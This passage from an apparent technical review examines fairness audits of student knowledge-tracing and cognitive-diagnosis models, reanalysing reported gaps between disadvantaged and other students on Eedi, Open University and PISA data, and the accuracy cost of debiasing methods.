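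The auditor can look for bias by comparing the observed gap in error rates with the gap expected if equally able students were treated alike. Calculating the expected gap requires each group's distribution of ability and the chance of moving on at each ability, estimated from both groups together. A much larger gap than expected, or one in the opposite direction, would suggest that the program treats equally able students differently. Equal error rates can also be a warning, because a program with one rule for everyone should not produce them if the groups differ in average ability but are equally spread out. However, if every item is harder for the focal group at the same ability, its estimated abilities will be too low, and the expected gap will already include the bias.

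## What have audits of neural student models found?

Most audits of student models compare AUC or ABROCA between groups of real students. In the widest-ranging audit of neural models, which appeared in September 2026, Dang and colleagues trained four knowledge tracing networks on two public datasets. On the larger dataset, all four ranked answers less accurately for students from poorer families. The gap was largest in AKT, the most accurate of the four and the only one with Rasch difficulty parameters. They concluded that AKT's accuracy had come partly to the detriment of disadvantaged students. The measurements are careful, but the conclusion is doubtful, because those students almost certainly got better predictions from AKT than from the other networks.

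### The gap on Eedi

The audit covers four networks: deep knowledge tracing, AKT, a simpler attention network called SAKT, and the memory network on which Yeung built Deep-IRT. AKT's difficulty parameter identifies the question a student is answering, while the other three networks receive only the question's concept. On Eedi, 27,613 questions fall under 296 concepts, so those three networks treat about 93 questions on average as the same question.

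According to *Results and Insights from Diagnostic Questions* (2021), Eedi offers mathematics questions with four answer options to students aged roughly 7 to 18, and the data run from September 2018 to May 2020. Dang and colleagues used 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students. They trained on 70 per cent of the students, tuned on 10 per cent and tested on 20 per cent. They measured poverty by eligibility for free school meals or the pupil premium, which is extra school funding for disadvantaged children.

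| Model | AUC, all students | ABROCA by free school meals | 95 per cent interval | ABROCA by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Memory network | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.012 to 0.025 | 0.003 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.012 to 0.025 | 0.003 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.016 to 0.030 | 0.004 |
| AKT without Rasch parameters | 0.766 | 0.018 | – | 0.003 |

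In the four full models, the difference between students eligible for free school meals and other students was larger than in any of 200 random shuffles of the group labels. The gap in AUC between the groups equals ABROCA, the area between their ROC curves, to three decimals, so the curve for eligible students lies below the other almost everywhere.

The intervals for AKT and the other networks overlap, but all the models were tested on the same students, which allows a more precise comparison. Dang and colleagues drew random samples of students and calculated ABROCA for AKT and deep knowledge tracing on each sample. AKT's ABROCA was higher by 0.005, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068. Training each model three times from different starting values changed ABROCA by at most 0.0006. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from chance or training noise.

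Removing only the Rasch parameters from AKT lowered its AUC to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, both in line with the other networks. It also changed how AKT's AUC for students under 13 compared with its AUC for those aged 16 and over, from 1.7 points higher to 0.4 points lower.

This is good evidence that the Rasch parameters caused both the extra accuracy and the extra gap. It provides little evidence about the architecture, because the comparison is really between networks that see the question and networks that see only its concept. When Mitton and colleagues gave deep knowledge tracing the question identifiers on a smaller Eedi sample, it reached an AUC of 0.768, slightly above AKT's 0.764.

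### Did AKT predict poorer students worse?

Dang and colleagues report the AUC gap between the groups but not each group's AUC, so each group's change must be estimated. The Rasch parameters raised the overall AUC by 4.1 points and widened the gap by about 0.5 points. If ineligible students gained the average amount, eligible students gained about 3.6 points.

The eligible students' AUC is very unlikely to have fallen. That would require the other students' AUC to have risen by less than half a point, and nearly all of the overall gain to have come from students with no recorded eligibility, who supply about three fifths of the test predictions. A school that replaced AKT with a concept-level network to narrow the gap would probably get worse predictions for everyone, including the eligible students.

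Whether AKT has the largest gap also depends on the measure. At a cutoff of 0.5, the groups' shares of favourable predictions differed by 0.110 in AKT and by 0.114 to 0.116 in the other networks. The equalized odds difference was 0.089 in AKT and 0.090 to 0.092 in the others. AKT has the smallest gap on both measures, though the differences between the models are tiny. Dang and colleagues prefer ABROCA because it does not depend on a cutoff, but a tutoring program that decides when a student may move on uses one.

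### A gap that a perfect model would also have

AUC depends on how spread out the students' chances of success are, and a small difference in spread is enough to explain these results. Suppose that a model is calibrated in both groups and that its log odds are normally distributed, with variance v among right answers and the same variance among wrong ones. Calibration then requires the average log odds of right and wrong answers to lie exactly v apart. The formula for the AUC becomes the standard normal probability of

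v / √(2v) = √(v/2)

An AUC of 0.765 corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.02, and an AUC of 0.747 to one of 0.94. If the log odds of eligible students were 8 per cent less spread out, deep knowledge tracing would show the whole gap of 0.018. For AKT the figure is 9 per cent. (These calculations assume that the other students' AUC equals the overall AUC.)

The same assumptions also predict the gaps at a cutoff of 0.5. The only other numbers needed are the groups' success rates, 0.529 for eligible students and 0.600 for the others.

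| Model | Statistical parity gap, observed | Calculated for a calibrated model | Equalized odds gap, observed | Calculated for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| AKT | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0.082 |

A model calibrated for both groups would therefore produce gaps close to those in the audit, but this does not prove that the networks are calibrated. Dang and colleagues did not measure calibration by group, which would be the most useful addition to their audit.

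Guessing is one reason why weaker students' chances of answering correctly might be less spread out. With four options, guessing keeps the lowest chances bunched just above 0.25. In the invented example below, a perfect model predicts every student's true chance on fair questions. Half of each group is 3 units of ability above the other half, so ability is equally spread out in both groups. Each group's average ability is set to give its success rate on Eedi.

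| Chance of guessing right | AUC, success rate 0.600 | AUC, success rate 0.529 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.817 | +0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.792 | 0.786 | −0.006 |
| 0.25 | 0.746 | 0.714 | −0.032 |

The observed gaps, 0.018 and 0.023, fall between the last two rows. It is hard to know which row fits Eedi, because each wrong option there matches a common misconception. A student who holds that misconception will choose that option and be right less often than by blind guessing. Real students also have more than two levels of ability. Still, the example shows that guessing alone could produce a gap of the observed size without any bias in the model or the questions.

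If the highest AUC achievable from the data is lower for one group, that could also explain why the more accurate model has the larger gap. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has an AUC of 0.5 in both groups and an ABROCA of zero. As a model improves, each group's AUC rises toward its own maximum, so the gap should tend to widen.

An earlier audit seemed to show the opposite relation between model type and fairness. In *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a neural network with boosted decision trees on data from the language app Duolingo. ABROCA between learners in developed and developing countries was lower for the network among Spanish speakers learning English (0.007 against 0.012) and English speakers learning Spanish (0.014 against 0.015), but higher among learners of French (0.006 against 0.003). They conclude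 that deep learning is fairer, but they did not test these small differences for significance. The French results are also hard to trust, since the network's AUC is 0.855 overall but only 0.71 to 0.73 in every subgroup.

### Other explanations for the Eedi gap

Dang and colleagues suggest that AKT's difficulty parameters may reflect differences in which questions each group receives. If teachers assign some questions mainly to weaker classes, and the network doesn't fully separate ability from difficulty, it will overestimate the difficulty of those questions. Dang and colleagues did not test this idea, but an auditor could do so by comparing the groups only on questions that both answered often.

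Biased questions would explain the evidence as well as item exposure does. AKT learns one difficulty per question for all students, and eligible students supply only 22 per cent of the test predictions for which eligibility is known. If a question is harder for eligible students than for others of the same ability, the shared difficulty will be close to the value for the majority, and AKT will rank eligible students' answers less accurately. Networks that ignore differences between questions cannot make this error. Removing the Rasch parameters shrank the gap, which would happen under either explanation. Only a test for differential item functioning could distinguish the two, and the audit did not include one.

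A third possible explanation for the gap is record length. Eligible students have 148 test predictions on average and the others have 180. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich*, a 2026 conference paper, treats equal accuracy for students at early and late stages as a fairness goal in itself, and Saputra found lower AUCs on a student's first question about a skill. But the difference in average length is too small to matter much. The first 20 answers make up 14 per cent of the average record for eligible students and 11 per cent for the others. Even if the AUC were 0.05 lower on those answers, the gap would grow by only about 0.001. Averages can hide a group of students with very short records, so a comparison at equal record length would still be worthwhile.

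Missing data also limit the result, because Eedi has no record of eligibility for 71 per cent of its students. Those with a record are not typical. They answered about 58 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for students whose gender is recorded. The gap may be larger, smaller or absent among students without a record, and neither the permutation test nor the bootstrap can show which.

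### Gaps on single concepts

Overall figures can hide larger gaps on particular concepts. Dang and colleagues calculated AKT's ABROCA separately for the 195 Eedi concepts with at least 100 test answers from each group. The median was 0.029, compared with 0.023 overall, but because the samples are small, shuffling the group labels within each concept still gave a median of 0.018. The 90th percentile was 0.055, compared with 0.042 after shuffling.

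Of the 195 concepts, 39 had a significant gap after correction for multiple testing, and the largest ABROCA was 0.122. Both numbers are probably too high. For this analysis, the researchers shuffled individual answers rather than whole students, which produces too many significant results, and they call 39 an upper bound. The largest of 195 noisy estimates is also likely to be partly inflated by chance. The list is still useful for choosing which topics a teacher or question writer should look at first.

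### When a different pass mark changes the result

The second dataset, OULAD, contains 166,875 assessment marks from 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The four networks had nearly the same AUC on it, from 0.839 to 0.841. AKT had no advantage, as one would expect, because each of the 188 assessments is its own concept, so a difficulty parameter adds nothing.

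ABROCA by gender was 0.015 to 0.019, and the models ranked women's results less accurately than men's. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing in three of the four networks. Differences by neighbourhood deprivation, disability and earlier education were not significant. For disability, this is weak evidence of fairness, since the test set included only 327 disabled students, with about seven predictions each.

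The marks run from 0 to 100, so the researchers had to choose a minimum mark to count as correct. They chose 70 for the main analysis because nearly all submissions reach the official pass mark of 40. They then repeated the audit with minimums of 40 and 60.

| Mark needed | ABROCA by gender | Result for gender | Result for deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032 to 0.039 | significant in all four networks | significant in all four networks |
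| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014 | not significant | – |
| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019 | significant in all four networks | not significant |

The results at a pass mark of 40 rest on little information. About 96 per cent of the test outcomes count as correct, which leaves roughly 1,100 wrong ones for both sexes together. The p-values reach 0.045 for gender and 0.040 for deprivation, before any correction for multiple testing. The change between 60 and 70 is harder to dismiss. In item response theory, each pass mark turns the same assignment into a different item, easy at 40 and harder at 70, and groups can differ on one item but not on another. An audit that reports only one pass mark can't show whether its result depends on that choice.

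### Reweighting and adversarial training

Dang and colleagues also trained every network with two standard methods for reducing bias. *Reweighting* changes how much each answer counts in training. An answer y from a student in group g gets the weight

P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Based on the success rates in the Eedi test data, a right answer from an eligible student gets a weight of 1.11 and a wrong answer gets 0.88. For other students, the weights are 0.97 and 1.04. In the weighted data, both groups have the same success rate.

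In *adversarial training*, a small second network learns to predict the student's group from the main network's hidden-layer values, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. The weight λ sets how much this goal counts relative to accurate prediction. The table shows ABROCA, with the overall AUC in brackets, for λ = 1.

| Data and model | Standard training | Reweighting | Adversarial training |
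|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi, free school meals, deep knowledge tracing | 0.018 (0.765) | 0.018 (0.764) | 0.018 (0.759) |
| Eedi, free school meals, AKT | 0.023 (0.807) | 0.023 (0.806) | 0.023 (0.800) |
| Open University, gender, deep knowledge tracing | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.840) | 0.018 (0.838) |
| Open University, gender, AKT | 0.019 (0.839) | 0.020 (0.838) | 0.004 (0.711) |

The memory network and SAKT behaved like deep knowledge tracing. The only large change in ABROCA was a reduction from adversarial training of AKT on the Open University data, which also lowered AUC by 13 points. The reduction in ABROCA was not statistically significant, because a model that predicts so badly has noisy ROC curves. Milder settings of λ, 0.1 and 0.3, left ABROCA almost unchanged.

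The failure of reweighting is to be expected. The method is designed to make predictions independent of group, so its main effect should be to raise or lower a group's predictions, which ABROCA does not measure. Reweighting may have narrowed the gap in favourable predictions, but the published comparison covers only ABROCA and AUC.

Dang and colleagues checked that adversarial training was working. At λ = 1, the second network guessed students' groups no better than if it had known only the size of each group. At λ = 0.1, it did learn something about gender from deep knowledge tracing, which showed that it was able to learn. They infer that the hidden states contain little group information that this kind of classifier can find, and that the gap comes from somewhere else, perhaps from noisier answers in one group. Another possible source is the spread of students' chances of answering correctly.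 If these chances really are closer together among eligible students, erasing group information can't spread them out.

### Audits of Bayesian knowledge tracing

Many tutoring systems still use Bayesian knowledge tracing, and researchers have audited it for longer. It gives each skill four probabilities: that a student knew the skill beforehand, learns it at each question, guesses right without knowing it, and slips despite knowing it. The chance of a right answer is

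P(known) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(known)) × guess

Bayesian knowledge tracing has no question difficulties and uses the same four parameters for every student. *Fairer but Not Fair Enough* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2019) showed that this can be inequitable when students learn in different ways. It also found that the additive factor model, a logistic model related to the Rasch model, may be more equitable.

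Differences in model performance between groups of students are often small. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors* (Zambrano, Zhang and Baker, 2024) covers 5,856 students in one American school district who used the mathematics tutor MATHia. The AUC was 0.783 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.779 for the others, 0.783 for African American and 0.780 for White students, and 0.790 for English learners and 0.780 for the rest. Across combinations of two characteristics, such as Asian students who are not English learners, the largest difference was 0.033.

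These results don't contradict those from Eedi. Disadvantaged students made up 72 per cent of the sample, so they had the most influence on the parameters. All the students came from one district, and MATHia's developers had spent years adjusting questions that the model predicted poorly. MATHia's results may therefore be weak evidence about a platform such as Eedi, which uses crowd-sourced questions in many schools.

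In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues used two years of MATHia data from 8,549 students. They had no reading test scores, so they used an existing model to estimate reading ability from students' first steps in the software and called the lowest quarter "emerging readers". Prediction errors were about the same size for emerging readers and the other students, but the knowledge tracing model tended to overestimate one group and underestimate the other.

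| School year and group | Share of right first answers | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, emerging readers | 0.687 | 0.708 |
| 2021–22, other students | 0.776 | 0.752 |
| 2022–23, emerging readers | 0.673 | 0.679 |
| 2022–23, other students | 0.748 | 0.733 |

The model overrates emerging readers and underrates other readers, just as a Rasch model without group information does on a biased item. An audit that compared only the size of the errors would not detect this pattern.

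The differences were much larger on some skills. The average prediction for emerging readers was 26 percentage points lower on "apply exponent" and 17.5 points lower on "identifying units", and it was lower on 36 of the 50 skills. Stinar and colleagues call these differences bias, but they don't report the groups' actual success rates on each skill, so the predictions may be accurate. The difference was only 0.9 points on "geometric transform", the fairest-looking example, because the model barely distinguishes between any students on that skill (AUC 0.512).

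Reweighting made no difference here either. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separate skill on the steps that need it, which fits item response theory better than reweighting does. A student who misreads a word problem would then lose less credit for mathematics. Someone would have to mark those steps in the Q-matrix.

### Answer speed and mastery

In *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Barrett, Day and Gal (2024) found that Bayesian Knowledge Tracing was biased by income support and gender. They attributed this to the model's slip probability, which ignores how fast a student answers. *An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Day, 2023) gives the detailed numbers from an undergraduate project on the same question, which used Eedi data for 12- and 13-year-olds.

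Of these audits, Day's comes closest to comparing equally able students. He treated a student as having mastered a topic after a run of at least 3, 5 or 10 right answers. Among these students, he divided the average predicted mastery of those who weren't eligible for income support by that of those who were. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment. The modified model multiplies the slip probability by 2.5 for answers in under a minute, by 1.5 for answers that took one to two minutes, and by 0.5 for slower ones.

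| Run of right answers | Ratio, standard model | Ratio, modified model |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1.320 | 1.179 |
| At least 5 | 1.134 | 1.063 |
| At least 10 | 1.098 | 1.057 |

Suppose, for example, that the model estimates an 80 per cent chance that a student knows a skill, with a slip probability of 0.1 and a guess probability of 0.2. After a wrong answer, the standard model lowers its estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16) = 33 per cent. If the student answered in under a minute, the modified model uses a slip probability of 0.25, and the estimate falls only to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.16) = 56 per cent. Both figures leave out the chance that the student learned the skill on that question. Eligible students gave a larger share of their answers quickly, and their accuracy was further behind other students' on quick answers than on slower ones.

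The ratios don't establish that the standard model is biased, because a run of three right answers is a noisy sign of mastery. If the groups differ in average ability, matching students on such a run creates a false difference between the groups, just as matching on a short test does. That difference should shrink as the run gets longer, as it does here. Doroudi and Brunskill also found that judging mastery by a run of right answers can be inequitable.

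The improvement also does not prove that answer speed was the cause. Day's modified model also replaced the separate parameters for each topic with their averages, and he reports that this change alone made the model fairer and more accurate. Its error was lower than the standard model's against the mildest definition of mastery (0.176 compared with 0.227) and higher against the strictest (0.242 compared with 0.195). The new model's estimates are higher for everybody, which tends to bring a ratio closer to 1.

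### Models that leave uncertain cases to a teacher

A model that defers its most uncertain predictions to a teacher could also treat groups unequally by deferring one group's cases more often. Mitton and colleagues report deferral rates by gender and school year on Eedi for a system that defers a fifth of its predictions. The rates were 19 to 22 per cent for girls, boys and students of unspecified gender. They varied more by age, at 15 to 18 per cent in Years 5 to 8 and 22 to 29 per cent in Years 9 to 11. Mitton and colleagues think that older students get harder questions, on which the models are less certain, and don't regard the difference as unfair.

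There is no breakdown of the results by free school meal eligibility, although the Eedi data include that label for some students. The results by ability allow a guess that eligible students may get slightly fewer human checks, because the system deferred the fewest predictions for the weakest students and eligible students get fewer answers right on average. The models also tend to be very confident when they predict failure on a hard question, and Mitton and colleagues warn that such predictions could harm particular students.

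Even if a system deferred the same share of each group's predictions to a teacher, the predictions it kept could contain more errors for one group. An auditor therefore needs the error rate of the kept predictions by group. For gender and school year, Mitton and colleagues report only how often the system deferred. They do compare errors by question difficulty, and at every level the deferred predictions were wrong more often than the kept ones.

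### Has anyone compared students of equal ability?

None of these audits matches students on ability estimated from questions that work the same way in both groups. Day matches students on runs of right answers, and the others compare whole groups. The audits therefore don't show whether any of the models has measurement bias as Tay and colleagues define it. Suk and Han provide the method for a matched comparison, but they applied it to decisions such as repeating kindergarten, not to knowledge tracing.

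An auditor could use the Eedi data to try to separate bias in the model from bias in the questions. The auditor could test the questions for differential item functioning by eligibility for free school meals, estimate each student's ability from the questions that pass, and then compare AKT's predictions on the same question for eligible and other students of equal estimated ability. Lower predictions for eligible students on questions that passed would suggest that the model is biased, unless the ability estimates were too noisy. However, if eligible students are as common in the training data as in the test data, the whole dataset has only about 1.26 million answers from them, or 46 per question on average. The test for differential item functioning needs hundreds per question, so the auditor could begin only with the most popular questions.

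## What happens when group information is removed from the model?

Nobody has settled how much of the gap between groups on a platform such as Eedi comes from the model, the questions or the students, but researchers have built methods to remove such gaps. These methods try to remove information about gender, region or family wealth from a student's estimated proficiency. Some shrink the gap far more than the reweighting and adversarial training that left the knowledge tracing results almost unchanged. This helps if the model had underrated one group. But if the groups' answers really differ, a model that predicts equal averages must be wrong about at least one group.

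### Splitting and filtering proficiency

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and improving fairness in cognitive diagnosis*, tested several well-known diagnosis models on PISA data and found that they usually performed unequally across groups, in patterns that differed from model to model. Their method, FairCD, splits each student's proficiency into a biased part and a fair part, and trains the two on separate tasks designed to keep the fair part independent of attributes such as region. FairCD uses only the fair part as the diagnosis, and they report that this worked on the PISA data.

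If the fair part is fully independent of region, its average must be the same in every region. Suppose the average proficiency is 0.6 in one region and 0.5 in another, and the two parts add up to the total. The whole difference of 0.1 must then go into the biased part, even if students in the first region have learned more. FairCD therefore can't distinguish a prejudice in the model from a real difference in what students know.

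Platforms such as Eedi often know the backgrounds of only some of their students. FairLISA addresses this by training on students with and without background labels, according to the survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024). A filter removes sensitive information from the student's vector while a discriminator tries to detect what is left. Training aims to minimise the mutual information between the vector and the sensitive attribute, a measure of how much one reveals about the other that is zero when they are independent. As with any adversarial method, the filter learns to remove only what the discriminator can detect.

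A newer method, FairWISA, uses no group labels. It infers stand-ins for the missing attributes, then retrains the diagnosis model to be fair with respect to them (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*). A school would have trouble checking the result, since nobody knows which real groups the stand-ins correspond to.

### Blocking the path from wealth

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis*, object that filters of this kind are too coarse. Wealth itself should not affect a diagnosis, they argue, but a good place to study should, because it helps students learn. Their framework, PSCRF, therefore tries to block the direct path from wealth to proficiency and keep the path through the home learning environment. It can be added to an item response model or to NeuralCDM, and it calculates proficiency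 as follows:

1. A small network turns the student's wealth group into a set of wealth features.
2. Another network combines the wealth features with the student's own vector to give general features.
3. A weighted average of the wealth features and the general features, passed through σ, gives a provisional proficiency.
4. The model repeats step 3 with an average student's general features, which isolates the direct effect of wealth.
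5. It subtracts a fraction β of the result of step 4 from the provisional proficiency, and passes the difference through σ again.

Three extra training goals separate the two kinds of features. The first trains the general features to predict whether the student has more than 100 books, more than one tablet, an internet connection, a computer for schoolwork and e-book readers at home. The second trains the wealth features to predict wealth and the general features to predict a false value for it. The third is a penalty on differences between the mean predictions for poor, average and wealthy students.

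The distinction between wealth and learning environment is hard to defend in these data. Zhang and colleagues measure wealth by PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status, which PISA calculates partly from home possessions, including books and computers. PSCRF therefore removes the index but keeps some of the items used to calculate it. When Zhang and colleagues use the father's education as the sensitive attribute instead, the features they keep include works of art and classic literature in the home. They selected these features for their correlation with the sensitive attribute, which can't show that having art at home improves a student's science performance.

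PSCRF also needs each student's wealth group to make a diagnosis. Like the extensions of NeuralCDM that use parents' occupation, it can therefore give different proficiencies to two students with identical answers.

### What happened to the PISA predictions

Zhang and colleagues used PISA 2015 data from 8,485 students in Australia and 5,777 in Brazil. The table compares the share of questions each group answered correctly with the predictions of NeuralCDM and its extension KaNCD, before and after adding PSCRF.

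| | Poor | Average | Wealthy | Gap, wealthy and poor | Australia | Brazil | Gap, Australia and Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 0.474 | 0.545 | 0.643 | 0.170 | 0.552 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| NeuralCDM | 0.514 | 0.586 | 0.679 | 0.165 | 0.591 | 0.329 | 0.262 |
| NeuralCDM with PSCRF | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.616 | 0.061 | 0.582 | 0.332 | 0.250 |
| KaNCD | 0.478 | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.187 | 0.565 | 0.303 | 0.263 |
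| KaNCD with PSCRF | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.627 | 0.099 | 0.568 | 0.303 | 0.265 |

Zhang and colleagues take the table as evidence that the plain networks overestimate advantaged students. For wealth, this is true of KaNCD, which overrates wealthy students by 2.1 points and poor students by 0.4. But NeuralCDM overrates all three wealth groups by about 4 points and gets the gap between rich and poor almost exactly right.

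PSCRF cuts NeuralCDM's predicted wealth gap from 0.165 to 0.061, although the real gap is 0.170. Predictions for poor students go from 4 points too high to 8 points too high, and predictions for wealthy students go from 3.6 points too high to 2.8 points too low. With KaNCD, the prediction for poor students was nearly perfect, and PSCRF makes it 5.5 points too high.

NeuralCDM widens the real gap between the countries from 0.163 to 0.262, and PSCRF hardly changes that. The model probably did not learn a prejudice about nationality, even though the country columns look like the worst case of bias, because Zhang and colleagues treat the two countries as separate datasets and a model trained on Brazilian answers would not have seen an Australian student. PSCRF's penalty works on wealth groups, so there is no reason to expect it to narrow a gap between countries. The wealth columns seem to describe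 only Australians, because in every row the three groups average to the Australian figure if the middle group is half of the students and the others a quarter each.

A cutoff of 0.5 would explain the widening better. If a calibrated model had NeuralCDM's AUC in each country and normally distributed log odds, 58 per cent of its predictions for Australia and 31 per cent of those for Brazil would exceed 0.5, close to the 59 and 33 per cent in the table. Zhang and colleagues call the numbers predicted probabilities, but they may be shares of answers that the model classed as correct. If so, PSCRF would still overrate poor students, because it would have classed 55 per cent of their answers as correct, whereas a calibrated model would class fewer than 47 per cent as correct. But the size of the error in its average probability would be uncertain.

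### Equal error rates and how PSCRF gets them

The main fairness result concerns false negatives, which are correct answers that the model predicted would be wrong. The table shows how much higher the false negative rate was for disadvantaged students than for advantaged ones, as classified by the PISA index.

| Version of NeuralCDM | Difference, Australia | AUC, Australia | Difference, Brazil | AUC, Brazil |
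|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background information | 0.104 | 0.787 | 0.159 | 0.768 |
| Wealth index as an input | 0.204 | 0.791 | 0.311 | 0.772 |
| Penalty on unequal rates | 0.081 | 0.786 | 0.123 | 0.767 |
| Adversarial training | 0.129 | 0.780 | 0.123 | 0.760 |
| PSCRF | 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.003 | 0.779 |

PSCRF nearly eliminates the difference and has the highest AUC, but it also uses background information that the version in the first row lacks. A plain item response model with one ability and no background information had AUCs of 0.798 and 0.779 on the same data, so PSCRF only brings NeuralCDM up to that level. Adding the wealth index to the item response model raised its AUCs to 0.808 and 0.796, and applying PSCRF then reduced them to 0.802 and 0.789. The fairer version was therefore slightly less accurate than the model with the same information.

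When groups differ in ability, near-equal error rates also suggest that a model favours one group over another among students of equal ability. This is consistent with the raised predictions for poor students.

Zhang and colleagues also removed PSCRF's training goals in turn from the item response version, using the Australian data, to test which ones matter. The plain model had a false negative difference of 0.083. The difference fell to 0.007 with only the penalty on unequal average predictions, and rose to 0.149 with everything except that penalty. Most of the fairness gain therefore comes from directly forcing the groups' average predictions together, and little from separating the causal paths. This is unsurprising, because the fraction β averaged 0.40, so the subtraction in step 5 removes only roughly 40 per cent of the direct effect of wealth.

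### The minimum cost of removing a gap

Forcing the averages together has a price that one can calculate. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, consider models that see a student's record but not the group label. If such a model must predict the same average success for two groups, its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible model by at least

p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R²

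Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the students, and Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions in the best model. R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the record explains. It is 0 if the record gives no information about the group and 1 if it identifies the group completely.

With equal groups, a gap of 0.1 and an R² of 0.2, the minimum cost is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.0125. The cheapest way to remove the gap shows where the formula comes from:

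1. From the student's record, calculate q, the probability that the student belongs to the group that is ahead.
2. Subtract c × (q − p₁) from the prediction, where p₁ is that group's share and c = Δ / R², here 0.5.

The average q is exactly R² higher in the group that is ahead. Subtracting c × q therefore narrows the predicted gap by c × R² = Δ, which removes it. The variance of q is p₀ × p₁ × R², so the mean squared change is c² × p₀ × p₁ × R², which simplifies to p₀ × p₁ × Δ² / R². Any other change that closes the gap equals this one plus a term that adds error without affecting the gap.

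In the example, a student with q = 0.3 gets a prediction 10 points higher. A typical prediction moves by 11 points (the square root of 0.0125), although each group's average has to move by only 5. The model has no information about who belongs to which group, so it changes many predictions in the wrong direction. An able student from the group that is behind, whose record looks like those of the other group (q = 0.8), gets a prediction 15 points lower.

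Removing group information can reduce accuracy more when a student's record predicts group membership less well, because the formula for the loss has R², the share of variation in group membership that the record explains, in its denominator. Hounzinhin and colleagues predicted each student's average assessment mark a step ahead in the Open University data (OULAD). The predicted gap was 0.029 for disability and 0.024 for gender, but the minimum loss of accuracy was 0.0185 for disability and only 0.0023 for gender. The record explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in disability and 6 per cent of the variation in gender. The loss was also larger for disability because the information that predicted it was closely tied to students' marks, so removing it removed much of what the model needed for its prediction.

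Removing the gap between the two groups' average predictions adds at most as much prediction error as giving every student the same average prediction. Removing half the gap adds a quarter as much error as removing all of it, 0.0031 in the example. The formula covers only the gap between averages, so the two groups' predictions can still be distributed differently. It also counts the correction of a biased question as an error.

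### Announcing the cost in advance

In practice q is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate a group score from the records. Hounzinhin and colleagues prove that a correction based on any such score costs at least the minimum if the underlying predictions are the best possible, and more if the score misses part of the group signal. They propose an audit in three stages:

1. Train the prediction model and the group score on one set of students.
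2. On a second set, estimate the cost. Abstain if there is no detectable gap, if the score carries no detectable information about the group, or if the estimate changes too much when the analysis is repeated on resampled data.
3. On a third set, apply the correction, measure the actual cost and check that no more than 20 per cent of the predicted gap remains in either direction.

The test used deep knowledge tracing on Eedi, with pupils whose eligibility for financial support is known and classes that the network had not seen. Disadvantaged pupils' share of correct answers was 8.2 points lower than that of the others. The network, which never received the group label, predicted a gap of 4.8 points, so it overrated disadvantaged pupils relative to the others even before any attempt to make it fairer. The table shows the effect of four methods, with the extra error given as the increase in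 the Brier score.

| Method | Share of the predicted gap that remains | AUC | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.719 | – |
| Erase the group signal from the hidden state | 61% | 0.693 | 0.008 |
| Erase it separately for each skill | 43% | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| Correct the predictions with a group score | 3% | 0.642 | 0.021 |
| Retrain with a penalty on the gap | 3% | 0.623 | 0.022 |

Erasing the group signal from the hidden state leaves most of the gap, because the network also uses the skill that the next question tests, and disadvantaged pupils get questions on different skills. This may help explain why adversarial training, which also works on the hidden values, left the gaps in the Eedi audit almost unchanged. An extra error of 0.021 is more than ten times the difference between the recurrent network and the simple count model on ASSISTments 2015, and corresponds to moving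 a typical prediction by about 14 points.

The analysis was repeated on five different divisions of the Eedi classes, and the estimate passed the audit's own check each time. The predicted performance loss was 0.018 to 0.023, and the measured loss was 0.017 to 0.027, within the predicted interval in every case. Those intervals were one to two times as wide as the estimate, so the audit gives only the order of magnitude. The gap stayed closed in four of the five cases. In the other, the correction overshot and reversed a fifth of the gap.

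On ASSISTments, where the researchers grouped schools by past performance, the audit abstained every time. In one of the five divisions, applying the correction anyway would have raised the Brier score by 0.26, making the predictions worse than predicting 0.5 for every answer. The abstentions seem to be the audit's most useful output, since a formula alone would have produced a number even in these cases.

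Hounzinhin and colleagues also removed the group signal from models that forecast how a student's results develop over time, on all three datasets. The altered model predicted a gap of 0.05 points for Eedi, where the observed gap was 8.5, and 0.1 points for deprived areas in OULAD, where it was 4.8. Errors were seven to eleven times as large as before, but this overstates the harm to accuracy because a running average barely changes between steps and is easy to predict. In OULAD weeks with a new mark, errors were 1.5 to 1.7 times as large. Removing the same number of directions that carried little variation left accuracy unchanged, so the larger errors came from losing the group signal and not from making the model smaller.

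### From predictions to help

A prediction affects students only through what a teacher or tutoring program does with it. To study this, Hounzinhin and colleagues simulated 150 students in two groups of 75 over 25 rounds. One group learned less in each round, and a program used a model's forecasts to decide how much help each student got. Every version of the program gave about the same total amount of help, so that none could do better just by giving more.

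| Goal of the program | Model | Final knowledge, faster-learning group | Final knowledge, slower-learning group |
|---|---|---|---|
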